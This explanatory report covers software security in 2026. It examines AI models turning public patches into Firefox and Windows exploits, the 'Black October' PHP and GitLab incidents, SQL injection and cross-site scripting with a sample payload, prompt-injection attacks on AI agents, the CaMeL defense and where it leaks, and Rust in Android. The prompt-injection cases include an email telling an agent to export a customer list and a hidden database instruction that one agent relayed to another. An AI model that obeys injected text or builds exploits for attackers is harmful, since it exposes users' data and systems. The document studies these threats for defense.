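Attackers without a leaked exploit can compare the old and new code to see what changed. In open-source software they can often do this before the patch is released, because developers add the fix to the public code before testing and releasing it. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). With closed software such as Windows, attackers must wait for the release and then compare the compiled files, which is harder.

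The security firm Mandiant looked at 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. In its later figures, the average time to exploit fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to five days for 2023. These averages cover only the minority of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In one case in September 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage their code, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

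A simple model shows why the change from a month to a few hours matters. Suppose machines get a fix T days after it becomes visible, on average, and the same fraction of the remaining machines gets it each day. The share still unpatched after t days is then

e^(−t/T)

| Average delay (T) | Unpatched after 30 days | After 5 days | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | under 0.1% | 29% | 88% |
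| 30 days | 37% | 85% | 98% |
| 243 days | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The last row uses Healey's average for organizations. If attackers need a month to build an exploit, quick updates protect almost everyone who gets them. If they need 12 hours, nearly every machine is still vulnerable when the exploit is ready, whatever the update policy. Quick updates still shorten a machine's exposure from eight months to about four days.

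### Eighteen Firefox patches and 21 Windows flaws

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how quickly AI models can turn a patch into an exploit. They used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each one, the model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers had removed Mozilla's test for the flaw. The model first had to write a script that crashed only the old copy. To count as working, an exploit then had to read a secret from a file that scripts aren't supposed to reach, again only on the old copy.

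Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.8, built exploits for two with its safeguards off.

Mozilla released the fix for the first of these flaws in Firefox 148. Xiao and colleagues calculate that an attacker who had started when the fix became public would have had the exploit 18 days before that release. Nobody had it that early, because the experiment used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. The test was also easier than a real attack because it ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, so the exploits didn't have to escape Firefox's sandbox.

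The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, all from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Instead of source code, the models had the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws within six hours. It then produced eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models produced a complete exploit.

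Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and turned one rated unlikely into a full exploit. Companies that use such ratings to decide what to patch first may therefore be delaying the wrong patches. Microsoft's managed update service takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

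### Six versions of Firefox, and Chrome

In June, an attacker who wanted to use AI to turn a public security fix into a working exploit would still have needed access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. By October, a free model, GLM 5.3, was enough. The Chinese company Z.ai had published it in August for anyone to download and run. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested the model.

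This test covered the whole browser. The researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some basic tools and everything that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that weren't yet in the released browser, then let it work without help for up to 48 hours. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work, although it looked just like a real attack except that it was framed as a security exercise.

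The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on computing. Epoch AI spent a similar amount on Firefox, over $100,000 in total, including preparation and early trials. The $1,000 figure is the cost of one attack on Firefox once everything was working, so comparing it with the Chrome total doesn't show that Chrome was a hundred times harder to attack.

Ament and colleagues don't explain why, and they don't consider the result strong evidence that Chrome would survive a better prompt or a stronger model. One possible reason is that Firefox had an extra weakness. The published fixes gave GLM 5.3 only limited control over the most recent versions of Firefox. The model also needed an unpublished flaw to reach the visitor's files, and Cornelißen reports that it found the same one by itself in every attempt. If Chrome had no such flaw within the model's reach, reading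 Chrome's patches would not have been enough. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, so running the same test on that version would help check this explanation.

Because the attack also used an unpublished flaw, the experiment measured more than the patch gap. If Mozilla had released every fix on the day it was written, GLM 5.3 would have lost only the half of its attack that used the published flaw.

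Rescorla worried in 2004 that a patch can alert attackers to a flaw they would never have found otherwise. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) offers some direct support, reporting that Mozilla saw signs that GLM 5.3 can use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had discovered. Attackers also have many more fixes to study, because Mozilla has released over seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. But leaving flaws unfixed has become riskier too, because the models that exploit patches can also rediscover flaws, as PHP's developers found in August.

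### Black October

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress and a large share of the world's websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) candidly describes how a fix was delayed. In 2024 a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its memory if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Nobody could find a way to exploit this. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party extensions, and the security team made decisions only by consensus. As a result, work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

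On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that an attacker without an account could use the problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. The developers planned to release a fix in late October. Two days before the planned date, the identifiers of two related flaws leaked online, and the patches came out on October 21.

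Attackers were already trying to exploit the two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, before the patches appeared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempts from October 17. Attackers made many more attempts soon after the patches came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

GitLab patched two flaws with the highest possible severity rating that month. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) explains that people who had installed the fixes of October 12 had to update again about ten days later. The second flaw had been in the program since 2014. Someone also tried to break into the GitLab server run by the volunteers behind the operating system Alpine Linux. The volunteers had updated GitLab, which was what the notice seemed to require, but they then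 found that the server was still vulnerable because the flaw was in a separate copy of the programming language Ruby, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of flaws and incidents from the same week, including Linux vulnerabilities that somebody had posted in the wrong group chat. People began to call the month "Black October".

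The confirmed damage was much smaller than the name suggests. By October 22 the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Much of the disruption came from precautions. Japanese banks and 32 British government services went offline, mostly so that staff could install the patches, according to Dowling (2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*).

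A week later the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Greig (2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*) also cites another firm, Dream, as reporting that a suspected Chinese group broke into servers affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the total at 25. The attackers needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control. Between October 26 and 29, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added eight flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies only three days to fix some of them. CISA had no information that ransomware gangs were using any of the eight (Lee, 2026, *Weekly Security Brief*).

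Lambert, who writes about open AI models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if anyone could have downloaded Mythos. Some weeks later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly stands by this, though he admits to being nervous. He points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit, for instance, still has to get people to visit the page. That is a good reason to expect less damage than the number of exploits suggests. But he was writing nine days after the PHP patches, and a careful intruder can stay hidden for much longer.

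On November 19, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Closing the gap

Vendors can shorten the gap by releasing fixes sooner and installing them automatically. Firefox and Chrome both moved to weekly updates in 2026. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since their exploits took less than two days. Mozilla can't release every fix immediately, because a browser needs several days of testing. Skipping the tests risks sending users a broken update. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

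Developers can also give attackers less to read. Mozilla has gone back to withholding the tests for a fix until the patch is out, since a test for a flaw also shows how to trigger it. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep the fixes themselves private until release where possible.

Mozilla plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times, so that the risky periods don't overlap. An attacker normally needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and publishing fixes for both layers together may let attackers get both flaws from the public code. Suppose an attacker can exploit any flaw whose fix has been published and has a 20% chance of finding an unpublished flaw in either layer. The attack always succeeds if the risky periods overlap, but only 20% of the time if they don't. Staggering the fixes is of limited use against attackers who can find the missing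 flaw themselves, as GLM 5.3 did every time in Epoch AI's experiment. Mozilla hasn't announced when it will start.

These measures do little for equipment that can't be updated quickly. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and household gadgets, which may have fixed maintenance dates, depend on the manufacturer for new software or have to run without interruption. Epoch AI is particularly worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. The hospitals' MRI scanners had the same problem in 2017. Similarly, an AI developer can replace a hosted model for everyone but can't update the copies people have downloaded.

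### Schneier's forecast

Schneier's forecast that AI will favor defenders depends on quick patching. A defender can search the code before releasing it, and once a flaw is fixed for everyone, attackers can't use it. This seems plausible for a browser that updates every week. Lambert expects an expensive and turbulent period while the software industry learns to work differently, but he thinks people are good at coping with such periods.

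The main objection is that software often isn't fixed or updated promptly. PHP's developers knew about the underlying problem for two years before they fixed it, and many of the servers that needed the fix were already running old versions. Better tools for finding bugs make this worse for a while, because each additional fix gives slow organizations more to install and attackers more to study.

Quick patching also does not stop an attacker who finds new flaws during the attack, as GLM 5.3 did against the latest versions of Firefox.

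Ament and colleagues do not predict whether attackers or defenders will end up with the advantage. Xiao and colleagues think having fewer flaws to patch would be a more lasting remedy, and they suggest starting by rewriting the most critical components in memory-safe languages.

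## Injection flaws: from web forms to AI agents

An injection flaw lets an attacker supply data that a program then follows as an instruction. For years, developers tried to protect websites by filtering out malicious input, but attackers kept getting around the filters. Google later almost eliminated the two best-known kinds of injection from its web applications by changing the functions its programmers use. AI agents now have a similar weakness, and nobody knows how to remove it from the model itself. Designs that limit what untrusted text can make an agent do have stopped nearly every attack in tests, but they keep the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

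### One search box

Suppose the photo company opens a website where people can search for public photos by place. The site keeps its photos in a database, which takes commands in a language called SQL. The programmer builds each command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT title FROM photos WHERE public = 1 AND place = '" + place + "'"
```

A visitor who types Paris gets a list of public photos from Paris. An attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead, and the database receives this command:

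```
SELECT title FROM photos WHERE public = 1 AND place = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the attacker's first quotation mark ends the place name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so every photo meets the condition. The site lists them all, including the private ones.

The obvious repair is a blocklist, a filter that rejects input known to be bad. Suppose the company rejects any search that has OR between two spaces. SQL doesn't need those spaces, so the attacker leaves them out. If the company then blocks the letters "or" everywhere, nobody can search for New York, and the attacker can use another SQL keyword, UNION, to add customers' email addresses to the results.

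A parameterized query sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The command has a question mark where the text belongs:

```
SELECT title FROM photos WHERE public = 1 AND place = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the visitor's text. It then looks for photos from a place called `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none.

| Search | Joined text | Joined text with " OR " blocked | Parameterized query |
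|---|---|---|---|
| `Paris` | Photos of Paris | Photos of Paris | Photos of Paris |
| `Martha's Vineyard` | Error | Error | Photos of Martha's Vineyard |
| `x' OR 'a'='a` | Every photo | Rejected | No photos |
| `x'OR'a'='a` | Every photo | Every photo | No photos |

The apostrophe in "Martha's Vineyard" breaks both versions that join the input to the command, even when nobody is attacking. The underlying mistake is mixing text with commands, and a list of attacks doesn't correct it.

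### The same flaw every year

Cross-site scripting is the same mistake with a visitor's browser in place of the database. If the company's site copies captions into its pages unchanged, someone can submit a caption that contains a script. When a visitor views the photo, their browser runs the script, which can do whatever that visitor can do on the site.

The remedy is output encoding. Just before the site puts a caption into a page, it rewrites the characters that have a special meaning there, so the browser displays a `<` instead of treating it as the start of a command. The right encoding depends on where the text goes. For instance, a link's address can carry a script without containing `<`, so it needs a different check.

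*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022), an essay on what software security can teach people working on AI alignment, describes a client who never applied this remedy. As a security tester, elspood tested the organization once a year and reported the same cross-site scripting flaw each time. The client kept extending its filter to catch the latest attack in the report, and the next year elspood got past it with a different one.

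elspood nevertheless recommends making such lists. The software industry tried many wrong ways to stop cross-site scripting before people understood what a correct fix looked like. Nobody could have known in advance which failed filter would finally persuade developers to stop inspecting what comes in and start encoding what goes out.

This seems right about the field as a whole, though one tester's recollection isn't enough evidence that the field needed so many failures. It clearly doesn't hold for every organization, because failures help only if somebody asks what they have in common. By the time of these tests, elspood knew the correct fix, and the client still added to its filter.

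### Changing the functions programmers use

Google built its defenses against injection flaws into its programming tools. Kern (2025) argues in *Safe Coding* that training programmers and searching for bugs never reduced these flaws enough. A large program has too many places where a single slip can let an attacker in, and the programmer often can't tell where a piece of text came from.

Google therefore created a special type of text for database commands. Programmers can build it only from text they wrote into the program themselves, and the database function accepts nothing else. If the photo company's programmer joined a visitor's search to a command, the program would not compile, so the search can reach the database only as a parameter.

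For web pages, Google uses templates that automatically choose the right encoding. It also uses Trusted Types, a browser feature that makes the functions most prone to cross-site scripting reject ordinary text. Using reports to Google's bounty program, Guðmundsson (2023), in *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, estimates that the feature prevents at least 61% of the cross-site scripting that arises inside the browser.

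Around 2014, Google was finding tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. Hundreds of applications built with the new tools now together average less than one report a year, according to Kern. Nobody has reported such a flaw in Google Photos, which used these tools from the start. The hundreds of applications that use the safe database functions have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade.

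Kern works at Google, and the counts cover only reported flaws, so others may remain undiscovered. But Google pays outsiders to find flaws, and these bounty hunters probably didn't lose interest in hundreds of its applications at once. By comparison, seven years of patching the old code in OpenBSD roughly halved the rate at which people found flaws in it.

The method protects only against honest mistakes. A determined programmer could put every letter of the alphabet into the program and then rebuild a visitor's text from those letters, one at a time. The database function would accept the result as trusted. Kern says this is not a significant problem at Google, because such code looks so wrong that honest programmers are very unlikely to write it.

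Experts also have to review the few parts of a program that still use the dangerous functions directly, and someone has to design a safe interface for each class of bug. elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of bugs impossible and found practical ones for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities.

### Why both flaws are still common

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

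One reason is that a safe function protects only the programs that call it, so someone has to rewrite older code to use it. Even Google exempts some older components from its rules until that happens.

The other reason is that the safe way is usually optional. The standard database function in the programming language Go accepts any text, so the joined command compiles just like the parameterized one. Google's tools reject the unsafe version and point the programmer to the safe one. Companies without such checks depend on every programmer to use the safe version every time.

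MITRE's ranking also makes the two flaws look more dangerous than they are. It combines the number of CVEs of each kind with their average severity, so it can give a lot of weight to flaws in programs that hardly anyone uses. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites.

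MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Cross-site scripting drops to tenth place on this list, and SQL injection falls out of the top ten. Command injection, in which a program joins a user's text to a command for the operating system, ranks first. Attackers therefore still rely heavily on injection, but mainly outside databases and browsers.

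### Prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account. Suppose the photo company has an agent answer its customers' emails, and one email tells the agent to forward the customer list to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent forwards the list. The developer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, because he saw that both exploit developers' bad habit of joining their own instructions to text they don't trust.

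A database can keep the command and the visitor's text apart because it follows a grammar and settles which words are the command before it looks at the text. A language model has no such step. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token, and any token in the sequence can affect that prediction. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and although the model has learned to take account of them, nothing forces it to.

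A perfect separation of data from instructions would also be hard to define. An agent can't summarize an email unless the email influences what it writes. Sometimes the user wants it to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. Whether a sentence counts as data or as an instruction then depends on what the user meant, which no grammar can determine.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. Evidence from 2026 is consistent with that. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, all through the same underlying flaw. One attack was on Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, and another planted false memories in an agent. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals were developing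 tools for such attacks by August.

### Detectors and trained resistance

Many defenses leave the agent's design unchanged and try to make attacks fail more often. Developers train the model to ignore instructions in data, mark untrusted text more clearly or add an attack detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 such defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to them. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

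Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even a detector that catches 99% of attacks is useless for security, because the attacker will look for the other 1%. If each attempt has a chance q of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of getting past the detector (q = 1%), an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The detector still has some use, because the company can notice the attack from the roughly 297 emails it stops. David C recommends logging failed attempts for this reason.

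Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 attacks against agents built on different models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into that zero, because adaptive attacks in larger tests have succeeded against every leading model.

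More training examples don't always help either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. elspood's client had a similar problem, since a longer list of past attacks didn't cover the next one.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that untrusted text will sometimes fool the model and limits what can happen then. It divides the work between two models. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the holiday photos. His address is in my last email." The planning model sees only this request and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

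```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment="holiday.zip")
```

The reading model then searches the email for the address. It can't use any tools. A third component, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

If the email contains an order to delete all the user's files, the reading model may well follow it. But the model can only return text, and no step in the program deletes anything. The program corresponds to the SQL command, and the address corresponds to the value that replaces the question mark.

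The comparison isn't perfect, because a malicious email can still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 had this flaw. To prevent this, CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each use of a tool, CaMeL checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might allow photos to go to known contacts but require the user's approval for any other address.

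### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, and did about as well on the tasks as other agents. Later papers report much worse task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports that it completed about 30% of tasks.

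Both works propose rival systems, so their authors had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. CaMeL's results also depend on whether the test supplies the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planning model has to write its program before it receives any data. The original tests supplied this information, as did those of Peters-Gill and colleagues. A later test that left it out would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

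Peters-Gill and colleagues proposed an extension to CaMeL and tested newer models. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, but it is still large for a company that wants a useful agent.

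These tests ran without any policies on the tags, so they don't show how policies affect task completion. In the tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with policies switched on, because its rules made many of the tasks impossible. In some tasks, what the agent should do depends on untrusted text, and a better planning model can't change that. The user can approve such steps, but people who get too many approval requests start approving everything.

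CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. *AgentSys* reports that CaMeL uses 6.09 million tokens in total, over seven times as many as an undefended agent. For agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen, the planning model has to prepare for every situation the agent might meet. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the resulting long plans account for most of the computing.

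### Where CaMeL leaks

None of the AgentDojo attacks worked against CaMeL in the later tests, but none worked against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL either, so resisting a fixed set of attacks proves little. A better reason to trust CaMeL is that its guarantee, though limited, comes from its design and doesn't depend on how clever the injected text is.

CaMeL fully trusts the user's request, so it can't protect a user who pastes malicious text into it. It also doesn't stop an email from making the model that reads it write a false summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists both problems, along with side channels, such as how long a task takes, that can reveal private information.

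Another weakness is that CaMeL checks one tool use at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that is allowed to disconnect a computer from the network only after a person approves. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. Their extension checks the whole plan before anything runs and, if the plan breaks a rule, sends it back to the planning model for repair.

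The most instructive failure happens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a managing agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. When they hid an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider, the messaging agent obeyed it, even though all three agents used CaMeL.

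The managing agent had written its message by joining the instruction "Send this summary to Julie" and the summary itself. The messaging agent treated the entire message as a trusted request from its user. The photo company's search box had the same flaw, but this system was designed to prevent it.

The repair is also familiar. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each message one field for the instruction and another for the data, and used software to keep anything from a tool out of the instruction field. On their 949 attacks, the average success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate fields. All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL had crossed from one agent to another in this way.

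### Cheaper limits

Parameterized queries take a programmer almost no effort, yet many websites went without them for years. CaMeL makes an agent slower, more expensive and less capable, so developers have much less reason to adopt it. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, as companies build language models into most of their applications.

Simpler limits can also reduce the damage. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The photo company's agent could then read a stranger's email but couldn't open the customer list while doing so. Under Meta's similar "Rule of Two", an agent without human supervision should combine at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating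 with the outside world.

Such rules exclude many of the jobs people most want agents to do. An assistant that reads incoming mail, searches private files and sends replies has all three abilities. David C advises that if a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for that job.

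## Android: writing new code in a memory-safe language

Around 2019, Google began shifting new Android development to memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. By 2024, the number of memory safety flaws reported each year had fallen by more than 80%. The new languages kept developers from adding new flaws of this kind, but people still had to find and fix the old ones. The early drop was also too fast for the new languages alone to explain.

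### How Rust prevents memory errors

Most programming languages are memory-safe. Java, for instance, has a garbage collector, which frees memory that a running program no longer needs. Microsoft (2019) explains that operating systems and network software usually can't accept its overhead, so their programmers use languages without this protection. About 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft assigned a CVE were memory safety flaws, despite code review, training and automatic checks.

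Rust is designed for the same low-level work and has no garbage collector. In Rust, each piece of memory has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner no longer needs it. Other variables can borrow the memory, but not for longer than the owner keeps it. The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, checks these rules. It rejects this example:

```
let caption = String::from("Beach");
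let title = caption;
let shown = &title;
drop(title);
println!("{}", shown);
```

The second line makes `title` the owner of the text, so the program can no longer use the name `caption`. The third line lets `shown` borrow the text, the fourth releases the text, and the fifth uses `shown` to print it. A similar program in C would compile and have a use-after-free error. The Rust compiler reports an error at the fourth line because the fifth still uses `shown`. Removing either of those two lines lets the program compile.

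Catching an overflow usually requires a check while the program runs, because the length of a caption isn't known at compile time. Rust tracks each buffer's length and stops the program before it writes past the end. The photo viewer might still crash on a 200-byte caption, but the attacker couldn't use the overflow to take it over. Rust avoids most of the slowdown of adding complete memory safety to existing C programs, because the compiler does much of the checking before the program runs.

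Some Rust code has to control hardware or call C libraries, and the compiler can't check that this code is safe. Programmers put it in blocks marked `unsafe`, which allow a few extra operations, such as reading from any memory address. *Rust Security Code Review* gives the example of an unsafe block that reads memory at a position supplied from outside the program. An attacker who can choose the position can make the program reveal whatever is stored there. Rust therefore rules out memory errors only if the unsafe blocks are correct.

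### Android's record

Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) and *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) give exact figures for some years up to 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) adds data for 2025.

| Year | Memory safety flaws | Share of all flaws | New low-level code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | C and C++ |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 21% Rust |
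| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 | C++ additions begin to fall |
| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% | About as much Rust as C++ |
| 2025 | No count given | Under 20% | Slightly more Rust than C++ |

The last column leaves out Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe. Together with Rust, they made up most of the new code in Android 13, released in 2022. From 2023 on, the column covers only Google's own code and counts lines added minus lines deleted.

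The share of memory safety flaws fell partly because other flaws increased, from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022, based on the counts and percentages. If there had still been only 70 other flaws, memory safety flaws would have made up 55% of the total in 2022. The number of memory safety flaws is a better measure, and it fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024.

These were also the most dangerous flaws. In 2022 they accounted for 86% of Android's critical vulnerabilities and 89% of its remotely exploitable ones. Google was still reporting about 20 vulnerabilities a month in total, but fewer of them were severe.

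### Why old code gets safer

In 2024 most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google argues that this code was getting safer as it aged. If a flaw survives for L years on average and has the same chance of discovery at any age, the share of flaws left after t years is

e^(−t/L)

For Android and Chromium, the browser code that Chrome is based on, L is about 2.5 years. At that value, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

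Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured lifetimes on a larger scale. They used project histories to estimate when 5,914 CVEs had entered the code of eleven open-source C and C++ projects, and checked their method against 1,171 CVEs whose origins people had traced by hand. Flaws lasted 1,501 days on average, or just over four years, with averages of 758 days for Chromium, 1,733 for the Linux kernel and 2,872 for PHP. An exponential curve fitted all but the very longest lifetimes well. With the overall average as the mean lifetime L, the curve implies that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

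Google cites this study as evidence that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. That overstates the finding, because the fitted curve shows half the flaws surviving at least 1,041 days, nearly three years. The curve also doesn't prove that older code is safer. If most of a program's code is recent, most of the flaws people find in it will be recent too, even if old code has just as many flaws per line.

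A better argument for Google's view comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who compared the age of flaws with the age of the code as a whole in four projects. The flaws were younger in all four, but the comparison could include only flaws that someone had found.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws people fixed rose by about 43 days a year. They think developers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as people fixed them. If people had instead been catching up and running out of recent flaws, the flaws' lifetimes would no longer have followed an exponential curve, but they still did. This explanation fits what Shi and colleagues found in OpenBSD and Firefox, where new code was not clearly getting safer.

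### Changing only the new code

Suppose the photo company has a large program in C, and its programmers add 100 memory safety flaws a year. If each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, the program settles at 250 hidden flaws, and people find 100 a year. The company could convert half of the old code to Rust at once, or leave the old code alone and use Rust for half or all of the new code. Assuming that the Rust code has no memory safety flaws, people would find this many a year:

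| Years after the change | Half of old code converted, new code in C | Half of new code in Rust | All new code in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 82 | 68 | 37 |
| 5 | 93 | 57 | 14 |
| 10 | 99 | 51 | 2 |

Converting old code helps immediately, but new flaws offset almost all of the gain within ten years. Using Rust for all new code has no effect at first but eventually removes nearly all the flaws, even though the old code stays in C. If people also find 30 flaws of other kinds each year, the share of memory safety flaws falls from 77% to 31% in five years, similar to Android's fall from 76% to 24%.

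Google's simulation is more gradual. The program doubles in size every six years, and the switch to safe languages takes ten years. By the end, the program has more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory safety flaws.

Google calls this process decay, but flaws don't disappear by themselves. If the photo company stopped looking for flaws in its old code, all 250 would remain for attackers to find. In the formula for Firefox, S = a / f, Rust lowers a, the number of flaws that developers add, and searching raises f, the share that people find. Google has continued to search, and reports that its free fuzzing service has helped find over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects (Google, 2024).

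The model also shows that the new languages can't explain the whole decline. Suppose the number of memory safety flaws in Android had been steady in 2019 and developers had then stopped adding new ones. If flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, people would have found about 83 in 2022. They found 85, although nearly four fifths of the new low-level code was still in C and C++. Rust could hardly have contributed much by then, since Android had supported it only since 2021.

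Something else must have helped. Over those years Google added tools that detect memory errors on users' phones, made it harder to exploit errors in how programs request and release memory, and expanded its fuzzing. Google acknowledges that other factors may have contributed but says that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable change. People may also have searched Android's old code less thoroughly than before, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

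### A thousand times fewer flaws?

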